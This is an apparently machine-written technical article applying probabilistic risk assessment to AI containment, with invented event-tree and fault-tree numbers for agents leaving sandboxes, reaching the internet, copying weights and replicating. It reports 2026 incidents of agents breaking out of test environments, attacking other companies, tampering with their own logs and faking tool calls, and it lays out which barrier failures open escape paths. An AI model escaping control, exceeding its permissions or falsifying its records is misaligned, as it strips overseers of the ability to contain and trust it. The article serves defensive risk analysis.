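# Event-tree and fault-tree modelling of AI escape and escalation

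## The terms: AI containment and probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will suffer a rare accident, and how bad that accident will be. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors, which had no record of meltdowns to count. An analyst lists the sequences of failures that could end in disaster, then estimates the frequency and consequence of each. The two main diagrams are the event tree, which traces a first failure forward to its possible outcomes, and the fault tree, which traces an unwanted outcome back to its causes.

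Researchers have since applied both diagrams to artificial intelligence. AI containment means keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set. The diagrams suit it fairly well because a system under test sits behind a countable number of barriers and has to pass most of them, in some order, to escape and stay out.

### What surrounds a model under test

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training sets the values of the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

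A model on its own only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model that a program connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs in a loop. The model outputs a proposed action, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. An agent with a long task may issue hundreds of commands, and usually nobody reads each one before it runs.

Some of those commands may do damage, so testers run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with its own files and restricted powers. In a common arrangement, the model's weights stay outside the sandbox on the developer's servers, which send the model's commands into the sandbox and read the results back. When an agent "escapes" such a sandbox, its commands take effect on machines they should not affect, but the model is still on the developer's servers, and the developer can end the episode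 by stopping them. If somebody (or the agent) copies the weights to outside hardware, stopping the servers will not stop the copy, though the copy still needs computers and someone or something to keep it running. In autonomous replication, the AI system copies its weights, obtains the computers and keeps the copy running without human help.

Several layers of isolation stand between an agent and that outcome. The innermost is the sandbox wall, the software that separates the agent's commands from the underlying machine. The next layer is the network rules, which control egress, meaning data or connections that leave a protected network. Some tests block all egress, while others allow a limited amount, for instance so that the agent can download software packages. Permissions add another layer, because an agent that can reach a server still needs a password or key to use it. Monitoring programs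 watch for odd behaviour, and people can halt the run. All of these count as barriers, but an alarm, unlike the sandbox wall, stops nothing unless somebody responds in time.

### Three questions, and a reactor

A PRA answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits these questions to a 1981 article by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* expresses risk in this sense as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence, written R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}. Multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding the results gives an average loss. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that this average is not enough for a decision maker who worries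 most about the extremes. Modern assessments add a fourth question, given on the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page: how confident are the analysts in the first three answers?

Early attempts at probabilistic risk assessment went badly. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the plutonium site that General Electric ran for the US government, proposed to study each link in the "chain of events" behind a disaster and then combine the results. Eight months later the company conceded that it could not get realistic numbers. Bartel reports that one reason was that the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know statistics. In the 1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the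 age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission did not believe the estimate and traced much of the error to failures that share a cause.

Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A decade later, Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission combined them with event trees in the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. It estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

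Critics objected to the number, and even more to the confidence of the executive summary. The NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but found that the team had understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute values. Two months later the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant losses and operator error as important contributors to the risk. According to the agency's historian Thomas Wellock in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident rescued the method. The episode suggests that a PRA can rank dangers usefully even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

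### Forward and backward

If a reactor's cooling pipe breaks, the break is the initiating event, the one that starts the sequence. An event tree then splits in two at each protective system, depending on whether that system works. The first split is whether the emergency cooling starts, and if it does not, the next is whether the containment building holds. Every path finishes in an end state, from a shutdown with no harm to a release of radioactivity.

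The event tree needs a probability at each split, but there may be no statistics on how often an entire emergency cooling system fails. Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate that probability. They start with "emergency cooling fails" as the top event and identify what could cause it, such as a pump that does not start, a valve that sticks, an operator's mistake or something a maintenance crew left disconnected. Logic gates join the causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. The analysts stop at basic events, which are failures for which there is data or at least a defensible judgement, and use these to calculate the probability of the top event. The fault tree also yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event.

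The analyst joins the event tree and fault tree by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each path that leads to a given end state, then adding the results, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes. For AI, the initiating event would be an agent's attempt to act outside its authorized limits.

That calculation leans on three ideas.

**Frequency** counts events per unit of time or use. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a country with 100 reactors should expect one about every 200 years. Similarly, an AI developer's exposure grows with the number of agent runs, even if the rate per run stays the same. Rasmussen's team would not extend the reactor calculation to the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because the NRC study covered the designs of its day and later ones would differ. This caution applies even more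 to AI, because models change much faster than reactors do.

**Conditional probability** is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Paté-Cornell gives the rule on which every path through an event tree depends:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox fails in 1 escape attempt out of 100 and that a monitoring program misses 1 suspicious session in 10. Multiplying the two gives 1 undetected escape per 1,000 attempts. But the monitor's miss rate is an average over all suspicious sessions, most of them clumsy. An agent that has already escaped the sandbox is probably more skilful than average, and the monitor might miss half of such agents' sessions. The rate of undetected escape would then be 1 in 200, five times higher. Each branch probability in an event tree therefore has to take account of everything earlier on the path.

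**Independence** is the special case in which the first event doesn't change the probability of the second, so the two probabilities can simply be multiplied. Suppose two backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100 (invented numbers again). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose half of each pump's failures come from a single maintenance mistake that disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The pumps then fail together about 1 time in 200, fifty times as often.

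An assumption of independence therefore has to be justified. The 1975 NRC team wanted to multiply the probability of a radioactive release by the probabilities of particular weather and of a particular number of people being downwind, so their study first considers whether violent weather might itself cause an accident. The team judged this highly unlikely, and added that such weather would also disperse the radioactivity quickly. The study states this reasoning openly, so readers can dispute it.

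### The method comes to AI

In an early application of these methods to AI, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. The catastrophe requires six conditions: such an AI is possible, somebody builds the system that improves itself into one, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. The paper adds influence diagrams to the tree to show how a decision, such as setting up a review board for risky research, would change the chance of a particular event.

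Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining enough advantage to dominate the world, including the use of other AIs as enforcers. Confinement is narrower and covers only restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, much like a sandbox. The containment branch has two parts, limits on the AI's self-improvement and containment of the superintelligence that results. The second part fails if nobody installs any containment or if the AI escapes it, perhaps by persuading a human gatekeeper or using a channel to the outside world that the designers overlooked.

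Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities in the paper because they thought many of the parameters too uncertain, but they hoped the diagram would still help people communicate and find places to intervene. The choice of gate matters even without numbers. They first describe containment as failing if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the later containment fails, then restate this as the AI improving itself *and* not being contained afterwards. If each part had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of containment failing would be 19 in 100 with "or" and 1 in 100 with "and". Barrett and Baum drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" for some branches on goal safety because they could not tell which gate was right.

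*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a general procedure rather than a model of one catastrophe, and includes a workbook for assessors to fill in. Assessors search systematically for hazards, starting from aspects of the AI system such as its capabilities and the tools it can reach. They trace causal paths from these to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. The estimates are broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, because nobody has the failure records needed to justify precise figures.

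The same paper raises a serious objection to fault trees. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network cannot be divided this way. An AI system can also fail in ways that no one included in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. For escape, the objection applies mainly to the AI agent. The barriers it probes are ordinary software, networks and people on shift, which an analyst can break into parts.

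In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a broad review published in December 2025, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues define risk modelling as both building scenarios that run from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. They found that most published work on AI does one without the other. Developers measure what a model can do and stop there, although a capability score is only an input to a risk model and doesn't measure how often harm will follow. Published estimates also tend to neglect the dependence between one event and the next, which is the monitor and pump problem described earlier.

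Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five fields combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. For AI, they sketch one possible arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk set in advance. They leave policymakers to set that level, much as Rasmussen's team left society to judge whether reactor risk was acceptable.

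Someone does have to choose it before a PRA can guide the design of a containment system. Let f be the number of escape attempts a year and T the highest yearly frequency of some bad end state that a society will accept. For a single path through the barriers the requirement is

f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ T

where each p is the probability that a barrier fails, given that the earlier ones already have. If attempts become ten times as frequent, the barriers together must become ten times as strong. The inequality leaves open how to share out the burden, and a weak sandbox with excellent network rules can satisfy it as well as the reverse. So how strong must each barrier be, and which of them can a laboratory afford to make that strong?

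## The event tree: stages from an escape attempt to sustained replication

Estimating how much each barrier helps requires an event tree with numbers on its branches, and those numbers are of little use unless two people reading the same records would agree on how far an agent got. The word "escape" is too vague to ensure that agreement. In August 2026, Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes* reported that Meta's AI had escaped its sandbox and hacked another company. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reported that in the same event Irregular, the firm running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. If so, the model did not have to break out of the sandbox to get online.

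### What counts as an attempt

A workable rule for the initiating event is that an attempt begins when the agent runs a command its operators did not authorise. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in autumn 2026 an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Under this rule, writing the scripts was a near miss, which is worth recording but does not count as an attempt.

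An unauthorised intrusion counts whatever the agent's reasons. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during cyber tests between April and July 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that the fictional exercises in those tests happened to use the names of real firms. A model in that position might mistake the real firm for the practice target, but nobody authorised the intrusion, so it still counts.

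*What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) recounts how Anthropic instructed a model to break out of its sandbox. The model succeeded, then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do. The breakout is evidence about a branch probability, the chance that an agent gets past a barrier once it tries. Because the operators ordered the attempt, it does not count towards the estimate of how often agents try unasked.

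Counting attempts is harder when agents work together. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a shared channel, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It makes more sense to count this as one attempt than as 700, and to count episodes in general, so that agents sharing a route or a channel make one attempt between them. Once an agent has found a way out and passed it on, the success of the others adds almost no information about the strength of the barrier.

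### Five stages and their criteria

The agent can then pass as many as five stages. An investigator could look up whether each criterion below was met. The probabilities come from an invented example, not a real laboratory.

| Stage | What the records must show | Branch probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox left | A command from the agent takes effect on a machine or file outside the sandbox | 0.145 |
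| Open internet reached | A computer on the public internet answers a request that the operators meant to block | 0.541 |
| Agent not stopped in time | No person or program has halted the agent or cut its connection by a deadline fixed in advance | 0.2 |
| Weights copied out | A complete, working copy of the weights sits on hardware the developer does not control | 0.0199 |
| Replica sustained outside | The copy is still running after a set period, with no human keeping it going | 0.25 |

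An agent may pass the first two stages within minutes, but they involve different barriers. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* describes the July agents leaving their sandbox, then moving from one OpenAI server to another until they found one with internet access. If they had found no such server, the sequence would have ended after the first stage. The sandbox had a very limited connection, which Gold explains was there to let the agents install third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. Using that connection as intended would not count as reaching the internet. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

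The third stage depends heavily on the deadline. The July agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th. They then went back to targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure until the 19th, when, as ITWeb reports, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting down the runs. Measured from 11 July, OpenAI would have missed a deadline of one day and met one of two weeks. The lockout on the 13th doesn't count as stopping the agents, because they were still running. A sensible deadline is shorter than the time an agent would need to copy the weights, because halting the original afterwards doesn't stop the copy.

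The criterion for weights is all-or-nothing because an event tree with two-way splits has no place for partial success. An incomplete copy of the weights counts as "not copied" because it will not normally run, but a developer should still take it seriously.

ITWeb reports a stricter standard for the last stage, from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley. They call an agent self-sovereign if it earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own computing and replicates in order to persist. The July agents did none of this. A replica that ran for months on stolen computers would also fall short, because it would have earned and bought nothing, but its developer would find it at least as hard to remove. How long a copy lasts without human help is therefore a better measure for an escape model than how it funds itself.

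All five criteria depend on trustworthy records, and the agent may have written or altered some of them. ITWeb reports that around one in five of the July agents researched how to tamper with their own records, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked tool calls, which are records of actions the agent never took. Logs from network equipment the agent cannot reach are better evidence than its own account of the session.

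### The example, path by path

Suppose a developer sees 10 escape attempts a year. The sandbox fails with probability 0.145, so 1.45 agents a year get out and the other 8.55 attempts are contained. An escaped agent reaches the internet with probability 0.541, so about 0.78 a year get online and the other 0.665 stay on the developer's network. Each of these two probabilities comes from a fault tree. Monitoring or a person stops four-fifths of the agents that get online, which leaves 0.157 a year with time to try to copy the weights. About one in 50 of those succeeds, and one in four of the resulting copies survives.

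The path that passes every stage has a frequency of

10 × 0.145 × 0.541 × 0.2 × 0.0199 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00078 a year.

Each of the other five paths ends at the first stage the agent fails to pass.

| End state | Frequency per year (invented) | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 8.55 | 6 weeks |
| Out of the sandbox only | 0.665 | 18 months |
| Online but stopped | 0.628 | 19 months |
| Online, not stopped, no weights | 0.154 | 6.5 years |
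| Weights out without a lasting replica | 0.0023 | 430 years |
| Sustained replication | 0.00078 | 1,280 years |

The six frequencies add up to 10.00008, which differs from 10 only because of rounding. They must total 10 because every attempt finishes in exactly one end state. A total of 9 would mean the analyst had left out a path, and a total of 11 would mean two end states overlapped.

Each probability is conditional on the stages before it, so the 0.25 applies only to copies made by agents that have already got past a sandbox, a network, a monitoring team and the protections on the weights. A test of average agents would probably underestimate this probability.

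The total can now go into the inequality that compares attempts and barriers with a tolerable frequency T. If society accepted one sustained replication per 1,000 years (another invented figure), the developer would pass with at most 12 attempts a year.

The end states are ordered by how far the agent gets, which can differ from how much harm it does. An agent that gets online and disables a hospital's network does more damage than a stolen copy sitting idle on a rented server. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their mildest grade, deviation, causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great harm and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.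 Sustained replication could fall into any of the three grades, depending on what the replica does next. A full risk assessment would therefore add another tree to each end state, but Stix and colleagues give no probabilities for those trees.

Stating the end state also avoids a dispute over what counts as "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An agent that gets online before someone stops it might therefore meet the code's definition but not the report's, though its end state in the tree is "online but stopped" under either.

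### Reaching the internet without leaving the sandbox

Five stages with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The example keeps only six because it assumes that an agent that fails one stage cannot pass a later one. This assumption makes the tree easy to draw, but the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic and Meta show that it is false.

In those tests the models had live internet access they were not meant to have. The event tree misclassifies such a case at its first split. Because the agent has not left its sandbox, the path ends at "contained", even though the agent is breaking into real companies. Two of the three firms that Anthropic's models breached did not know until Anthropic told them.

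The repair is an extra split at the very start, for whether the test environment is in fact cut off from the internet. Suppose it is not in one attempt out of 20. Then 0.5 attempts a year begin online. The remaining 9.5 pass through the sandbox and the network as before and put another 0.745 online. The total is about 1.25 a year, almost 60% more than in the original tree, from a mistake that affects only 5% of attempts. (This variation and those that follow are invented too, and each starts again from the original tree.)

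The new branch needs its own probabilities for the later stages. Staff who believe a test is offline may not be watching for outside traffic, so the chance of missing the agent could be well above 0.2. An agent that never left its sandbox also has no foothold on the developer's internal servers, so its chance of getting at the weights could be far below 0.0199.

### Breaking in and breaking out

The same cases show another gap in the tree. Sourbut (2026), in the October essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things that news reports tend to conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He regards the first two as having already happened and the other two as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

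Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system through technical means or trickery. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* gives an example of trickery, in which models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick humans into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Breaking out corresponds roughly to the tree's first two stages. The July agents did both, breaking out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models only broke in, while Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only broke out. During a test by the security firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 used a leak in its sandbox to get online. Digital Trends reports that it then found the answers to its assigned problems already public on GitHub and copied them.

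The five-stage tree has no split for whether the agent broke into someone else's systems, so it could put Kimi K3's copied homework in the same end state as the attack on Hugging Face. Adding that split at each point where an agent gets online would divide both online end states in two, according to whether anyone else's systems were harmed. The frequency of sustained replication would stay the same, but a regulator concerned about damage to third parties would have a separate frequency for it.

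### Escape without copying the weights

Sourbut's third type, full escape, most closely matches sustained replication, the last stage of the tree. The tree includes only one route to that stage, theft of the weights, but at least two others exist.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and an agent running on it has no need to steal them. If only the example's fourth probability changes, to 1, sustained replication happens 0.039 times a year, or about once in 25 years, which is 50 times as often as before. This estimate is probably too high, because the 0.25 at the last stage was meant for agents skilled enough to steal guarded weights, and downloading a public file takes no such skill. But the calculation also assumes a sandbox, network rules and someone watching. A person who runs the model at home may have none of these, in which case an attempt has to pass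 only the last stage to produce a lasting replica. The original developer also has no way to count the attempts.

In the other route, an agent copies itself without moving the weights. Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's program sends text to the model and receives its output. Agents that use the same model differ mostly in their text, which includes their instructions, notes and memory of earlier work. The files that define an agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a leading model are more than a million times larger. An agent could copy its text files to a rented server, install the program and call the model with a stolen access key or an account it pays for. The copy would act much like the original.

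This route needs a three-way split after "not stopped in time". Suppose 0.157 agents a year get this far, and each has a 0.0199 probability of copying the weights, as before, and a 0.1 probability of copying only its text files. The rest do neither. (An agent that does both counts under weights, so that the branches don't overlap.) If one in four text-only copies lasts, a lasting text-only copy occurs 0.0039 times a year, five times the frequency of sustained replication in the original tree.

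The two outcomes should have separate end states because their remedies differ. The developer can stop a text-only copy by closing the account it uses, if someone can identify that account among those of its paying customers. No comparable remedy works against stolen weights. The distinction matters less if the agent can switch to another company's model or an open-weight one, because closing the account then only interrupts it.

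### Never leaving the building

One of the worst failures, an internal rogue deployment, might fall under the end state "out of the sandbox only", which sounds like the mildest. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as one in which the model runs without the developer's safety measures. It is external if it follows the theft of the weights and internal if it runs on the developer's own computers. For example, an agent working on AI development might use its access to the weights and processors to start a copy that nobody monitors.

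Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, suggests that internal deployments may be much harder to prevent than theft of the weights. A limit on uploads might catch the theft because the weights file is so large, but an internal copy doesn't have to get past such a limit. Internal deployments are easier to end, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can switch it all off, although doing so is expensive. Redwood Research argues that even with only ten processors for an hour, an AI could take thousands of unmonitored steps in search of a more lasting foothold.

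In the example, 0.665 agents a year leave the sandbox without getting online. If one in 20 of them started an unmonitored copy on internal machines, that would happen about once in 30 years, more than 40 times as often as sustained replication outside. The new branch then needs a split for whether the developer finds the copy in time. It also needs a second entry point for agents that get online and then return, a path missing from a tree that only runs outward. The July agents reached Hugging Face and then came back, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing.

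Some internal cases need a separate event tree rather than extra branches, because each tree starts from a single initiating event. An agent whose ordinary job gives it access to the weights may have no sandbox to leave, so its sequence starts with the unauthorised launch of a copy. Sourbut's fourth type, insider infiltration, probably belongs in this separate tree too.

Some possible harms do not involve an unmonitored copy. After the July attack, Redwood Research warned that unsanctioned coordination among agents could deeply compromise a company's security systems or spread patterns of behaviour into future models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model that helps to build its successors could fudge some numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards false leads. Such a model might never run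 a command outside its permissions, in which case the five-stage tree would not record an escape attempt.

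## The fault tree and its minimal cut sets

The invented event tree used probabilities of 0.145 for leaving the sandbox, 0.541 for then reaching the internet and 0.0199 for copying the weights. All three come from a fault tree, which starts with the weights leaving and works back to the flaws and mistakes that would allow it.

The method's standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), grew out of a course for NRC staff. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as the leading technical source on how to build a fault tree. The 1981 handbook advises choosing the top event carefully, because one that is too general makes the tree unmanageable and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. "The AI escapes" would be too general, so the top event in the example is that a complete copy of the weights leaves the developer's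 control during an escape attempt. The tree takes the attempt as given, so it yields a probability per attempt, and the event tree supplies the rate of ten attempts a year.

### Seven basic events and two kinds of gate

The example has seven basic events. A credential here is a password or key, and the sandbox host is the machine the sandbox runs on.

| Letter | Basic event | Probability per attempt (invented) |
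|---|---|---|
| A | Usable flaw in the sandbox | 0.1 |
| B | Open route from the sandbox host to the internet | 0.3 |
| X | Live internet left on by mistake | 0.05 |
| C | Exposed credential to the weight store | 0.1 |
| E | Failed limit on outgoing data | 0.1 |
| K | Exposed administrator credential that opens the store and lifts the limit | 0.01 |
| M | Monitoring fails to stop the agent | 0.2 |

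An analyst could split M further into an alarm that never sounds and an engineer who doesn't respond to an alarm, but the split only helps if somebody knows how often each happens.

Gates connect these events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues also point out that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of its output. For example, a valve stuck closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test is still a valve stuck closed. The inputs to an AND gate are instead separate events that together cause the output.

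This helps analysts catch mistakes. For example, someone might put "exposed credential" under an OR gate directly below "weights leave". An exposed credential opens the store, but it is not a kind of weight theft. The file still has to get past the limit on outgoing data, so the tree is missing an AND gate that joins C to E.

For the weights to leave in the example, five conditions must hold together, so they meet at an AND gate:

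- The agent's commands take effect outside the sandbox (A or X).
- The agent has a connection to the internet (B or X).
- It can open the weight store (C or K).
- It can send out a file as large as the weights (E or K).
- Monitoring fails to stop it (M).

The live connection (X) appears twice in the tree because it takes the agent past the sandbox and the network rules at once. The administrator credential (K) also appears twice because it both opens the store and removes the limit.

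X counts as a way out of the sandbox, even though an agent with a live connection has not broken anything, because the agent's requests take effect on outside computers. The event tree's first criterion requires nothing more, so the 0.145 in the original tree already includes live connections. The variation that put 1.25 agents a year online gave X its own split, which makes sense only if the 0.145 excludes live connections. An analyst should use only one of these treatments, because using both counts the mistake twice.

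### From sixteen combinations to four

Engineers write AND as multiplication and OR as addition, so the whole tree fits on one line:

Top = (A + X)(B + X)(C + K)(E + K)M

Multiplying out the brackets gives 16 combinations of events, most of them redundant. The first two brackets, for instance, produce

(A + X)(B + X) = AB + AX + XB + XX

Two rules of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, shorten this expression. The idempotent law reduces XX to X, since repeating an event adds nothing. The law of absorption removes AX and XB, because X alone is enough. This leaves AB + X, which means the agent gets online either through a sandbox flaw and an open route together, or through a live connection.

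The next two brackets reduce in the same way, to CE + K. The tree is now

Top = (AB + X)(CE + K)M

and multiplying this out gives

Top = ABCEM + ABKM + XCEM + XKM

These are the four minimal cut sets. If any one event in a set does not occur, the others in that set are not enough by themselves to release the weights.

| Cut set | What happens | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| ABCEM | The agent gets out through a flaw, finds a route online, opens the store with an exposed credential and gets past a failed limit, and monitoring misses it | 0.00006 |
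| ABKM | The agent gets out and online the same way, then uses the administrator credential unnoticed | 0.00006 |
| XCEM | The internet was already on, the store credential and the limit both fail, and monitoring misses it | 0.0001 |
| XKM | The internet was already on, and the agent uses the administrator credential unnoticed | 0.0001 |

An analyst can start the substitution at the top or the bottom of the fault tree. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, notes that working from the bottom usually takes more computation but also yields the cut sets of every intermediate event. The event tree needs those cut sets too, because its branches correspond to intermediate events such as "the agent gets online".

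### Adding up the cut sets

Each probability in the table is the product of the probabilities of the events in the set. The probability of ABKM, for example, is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2. This assumes the events are independent. A shared cause would make the true probability higher.

The four probabilities add up to 0.00032. Adding them is called the rare-event approximation, and it slightly overstates the answer because two cut sets can occur in the same attempt. If an agent has a sandbox flaw, an open route and a live connection all at once, the sum counts that attempt under both AB and X. The exact calculation subtracts the overlap:

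P(AB or X) = 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.0015 = 0.0785

P(CE or K) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199

P(top) = 0.0785 × 0.0199 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000312

The approximation is about 2.4% too high. According to Vesely and colleagues, it is generally within 10% of the true value when the total is below 0.1, and any error is on the cautious side.

The overestimate from adding cut-set probabilities grows as failures become more common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65. This matters more for AI than for reactors, because a barrier that stops most of today's agents might stop few of next year's. Suppose a capable agent meets a careless developer, so that A, B, C, E and M each have a probability of 0.9, and X and K each have a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of the four cut sets then add up to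 1.54, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact method gives 0.74.

### Why the network branch is 0.541

B, the open route from the sandbox host to the internet, has a probability of 0.3, but this is the wrong value for the event tree's second branch.

Imagine 1,000 attempts. In 50 of them someone has left the internet on. In 95 of the other 950 the agent finds a usable sandbox flaw. That makes 145 exits, which agrees with the formula:

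P(A or X) = 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145

The 50 agents with a live connection are online already. Of the 95 that came through the flaw alone, 30%, or 28.5 on average, find an open route. So 78.5 of the 145 get online, and

P(network given sandbox exit) = 0.0785 / 0.145 ≈ 0.541

The 0.3 would be right only for agents that had to find their own way from the sandbox host to the internet. About a third of the agents that got out did not have to do this. Using 0.3 for all of them would reduce the probability of the top event from 0.000312 to 0.000173.

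Multiplying the probabilities of the original five conditions as if they were independent is an even worse mistake. The probabilities of A or X, B or X, C or K, E or K, and M are 0.145, 0.335, 0.109, 0.109 and 0.2, and their product is about 0.000115, little more than a third of the right answer. X is a single mistake that satisfies two conditions, but the multiplication treats it as two independent events. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the error with an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event. If that event has a probability of 0.1, so does the gate, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01. Boolean reduction avoids the error by removing the repetition before multiplication.

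The event tree and the fault tree agree when given the right conditional probabilities. The probabilities on the event tree's first four branches multiply to 0.145 × 0.541 × 0.2 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.000312. At ten attempts a year, this means the weights leave about once every 320 years.

The example also gives C and K the same probabilities however the agent got online, a simplification that does not show up in the algebra. An agent that used a live connection may never have been on the developer's internal servers, where the credentials are. Vesely and colleagues handle this kind of dependence by writing the condition into the event, so that C becomes "exposed credential within reach, given X". If credentials were within reach only a tenth as often after a live connection, the combined probability of the two sets containing X would fall from 0.0002 to 0.00002, and the total would fall to 0.00014,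 less than half the original.

### What the sets show without any numbers

An analyst can learn a good deal from the four cut sets with the probability column covered up.

M is in every minimal cut set, so in this tree the weights can't get out unless monitoring fails. Each of the other six events is missing from at least one set. For example, XCEM and XKM would still be possible even if the sandbox had no flaws.

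*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, a 2023 comparison of the three methods, describes small cut sets as pointers to a system's vulnerabilities. The short set XKM has only three events: someone left the internet on, someone exposed an administrator credential and monitoring missed the agent. If a developer has a rule that no single failure may release the weights, they can check it by searching for cut sets with one event. The example has none, because the AND gate at the top of the tree requires a way online, a way to take the weights and a failure of monitoring. Vesely and colleagues recommend placing AND gates near the top for this reason. Their counterexample is the family car, which a single failure can immobilise.

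XKM is short because X replaces both A and B, and K replaces both C and E. A developer who counts five layers of protection between the agent and the outside world has only three on this path.

Shortcuts are easy to overlook. Vesely and colleagues often set their students a problem about a pump that fills a pressure tank. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch sticks. Both work through the same relay, so if the relay's contacts jam shut, the pump runs until the tank bursts. The most common mistake students made was going straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and missing the relay, which accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst. Leaving X out of the escape example would similarly lower the calculated probability of the top event to 0.00012, less than 40% of the full figure.

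In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) found that in 20 of 22 incidents the agent's environment allowed the out-of-scope effect. This is evidence that something like X belongs in a real tree, and it suggests that a tree containing only clever break-outs would leave out much of what has gone wrong so far. It does not show how probable X is, because an environment can be permissive without a live connection, and blocked attempts are probably less likely to become known as incidents.

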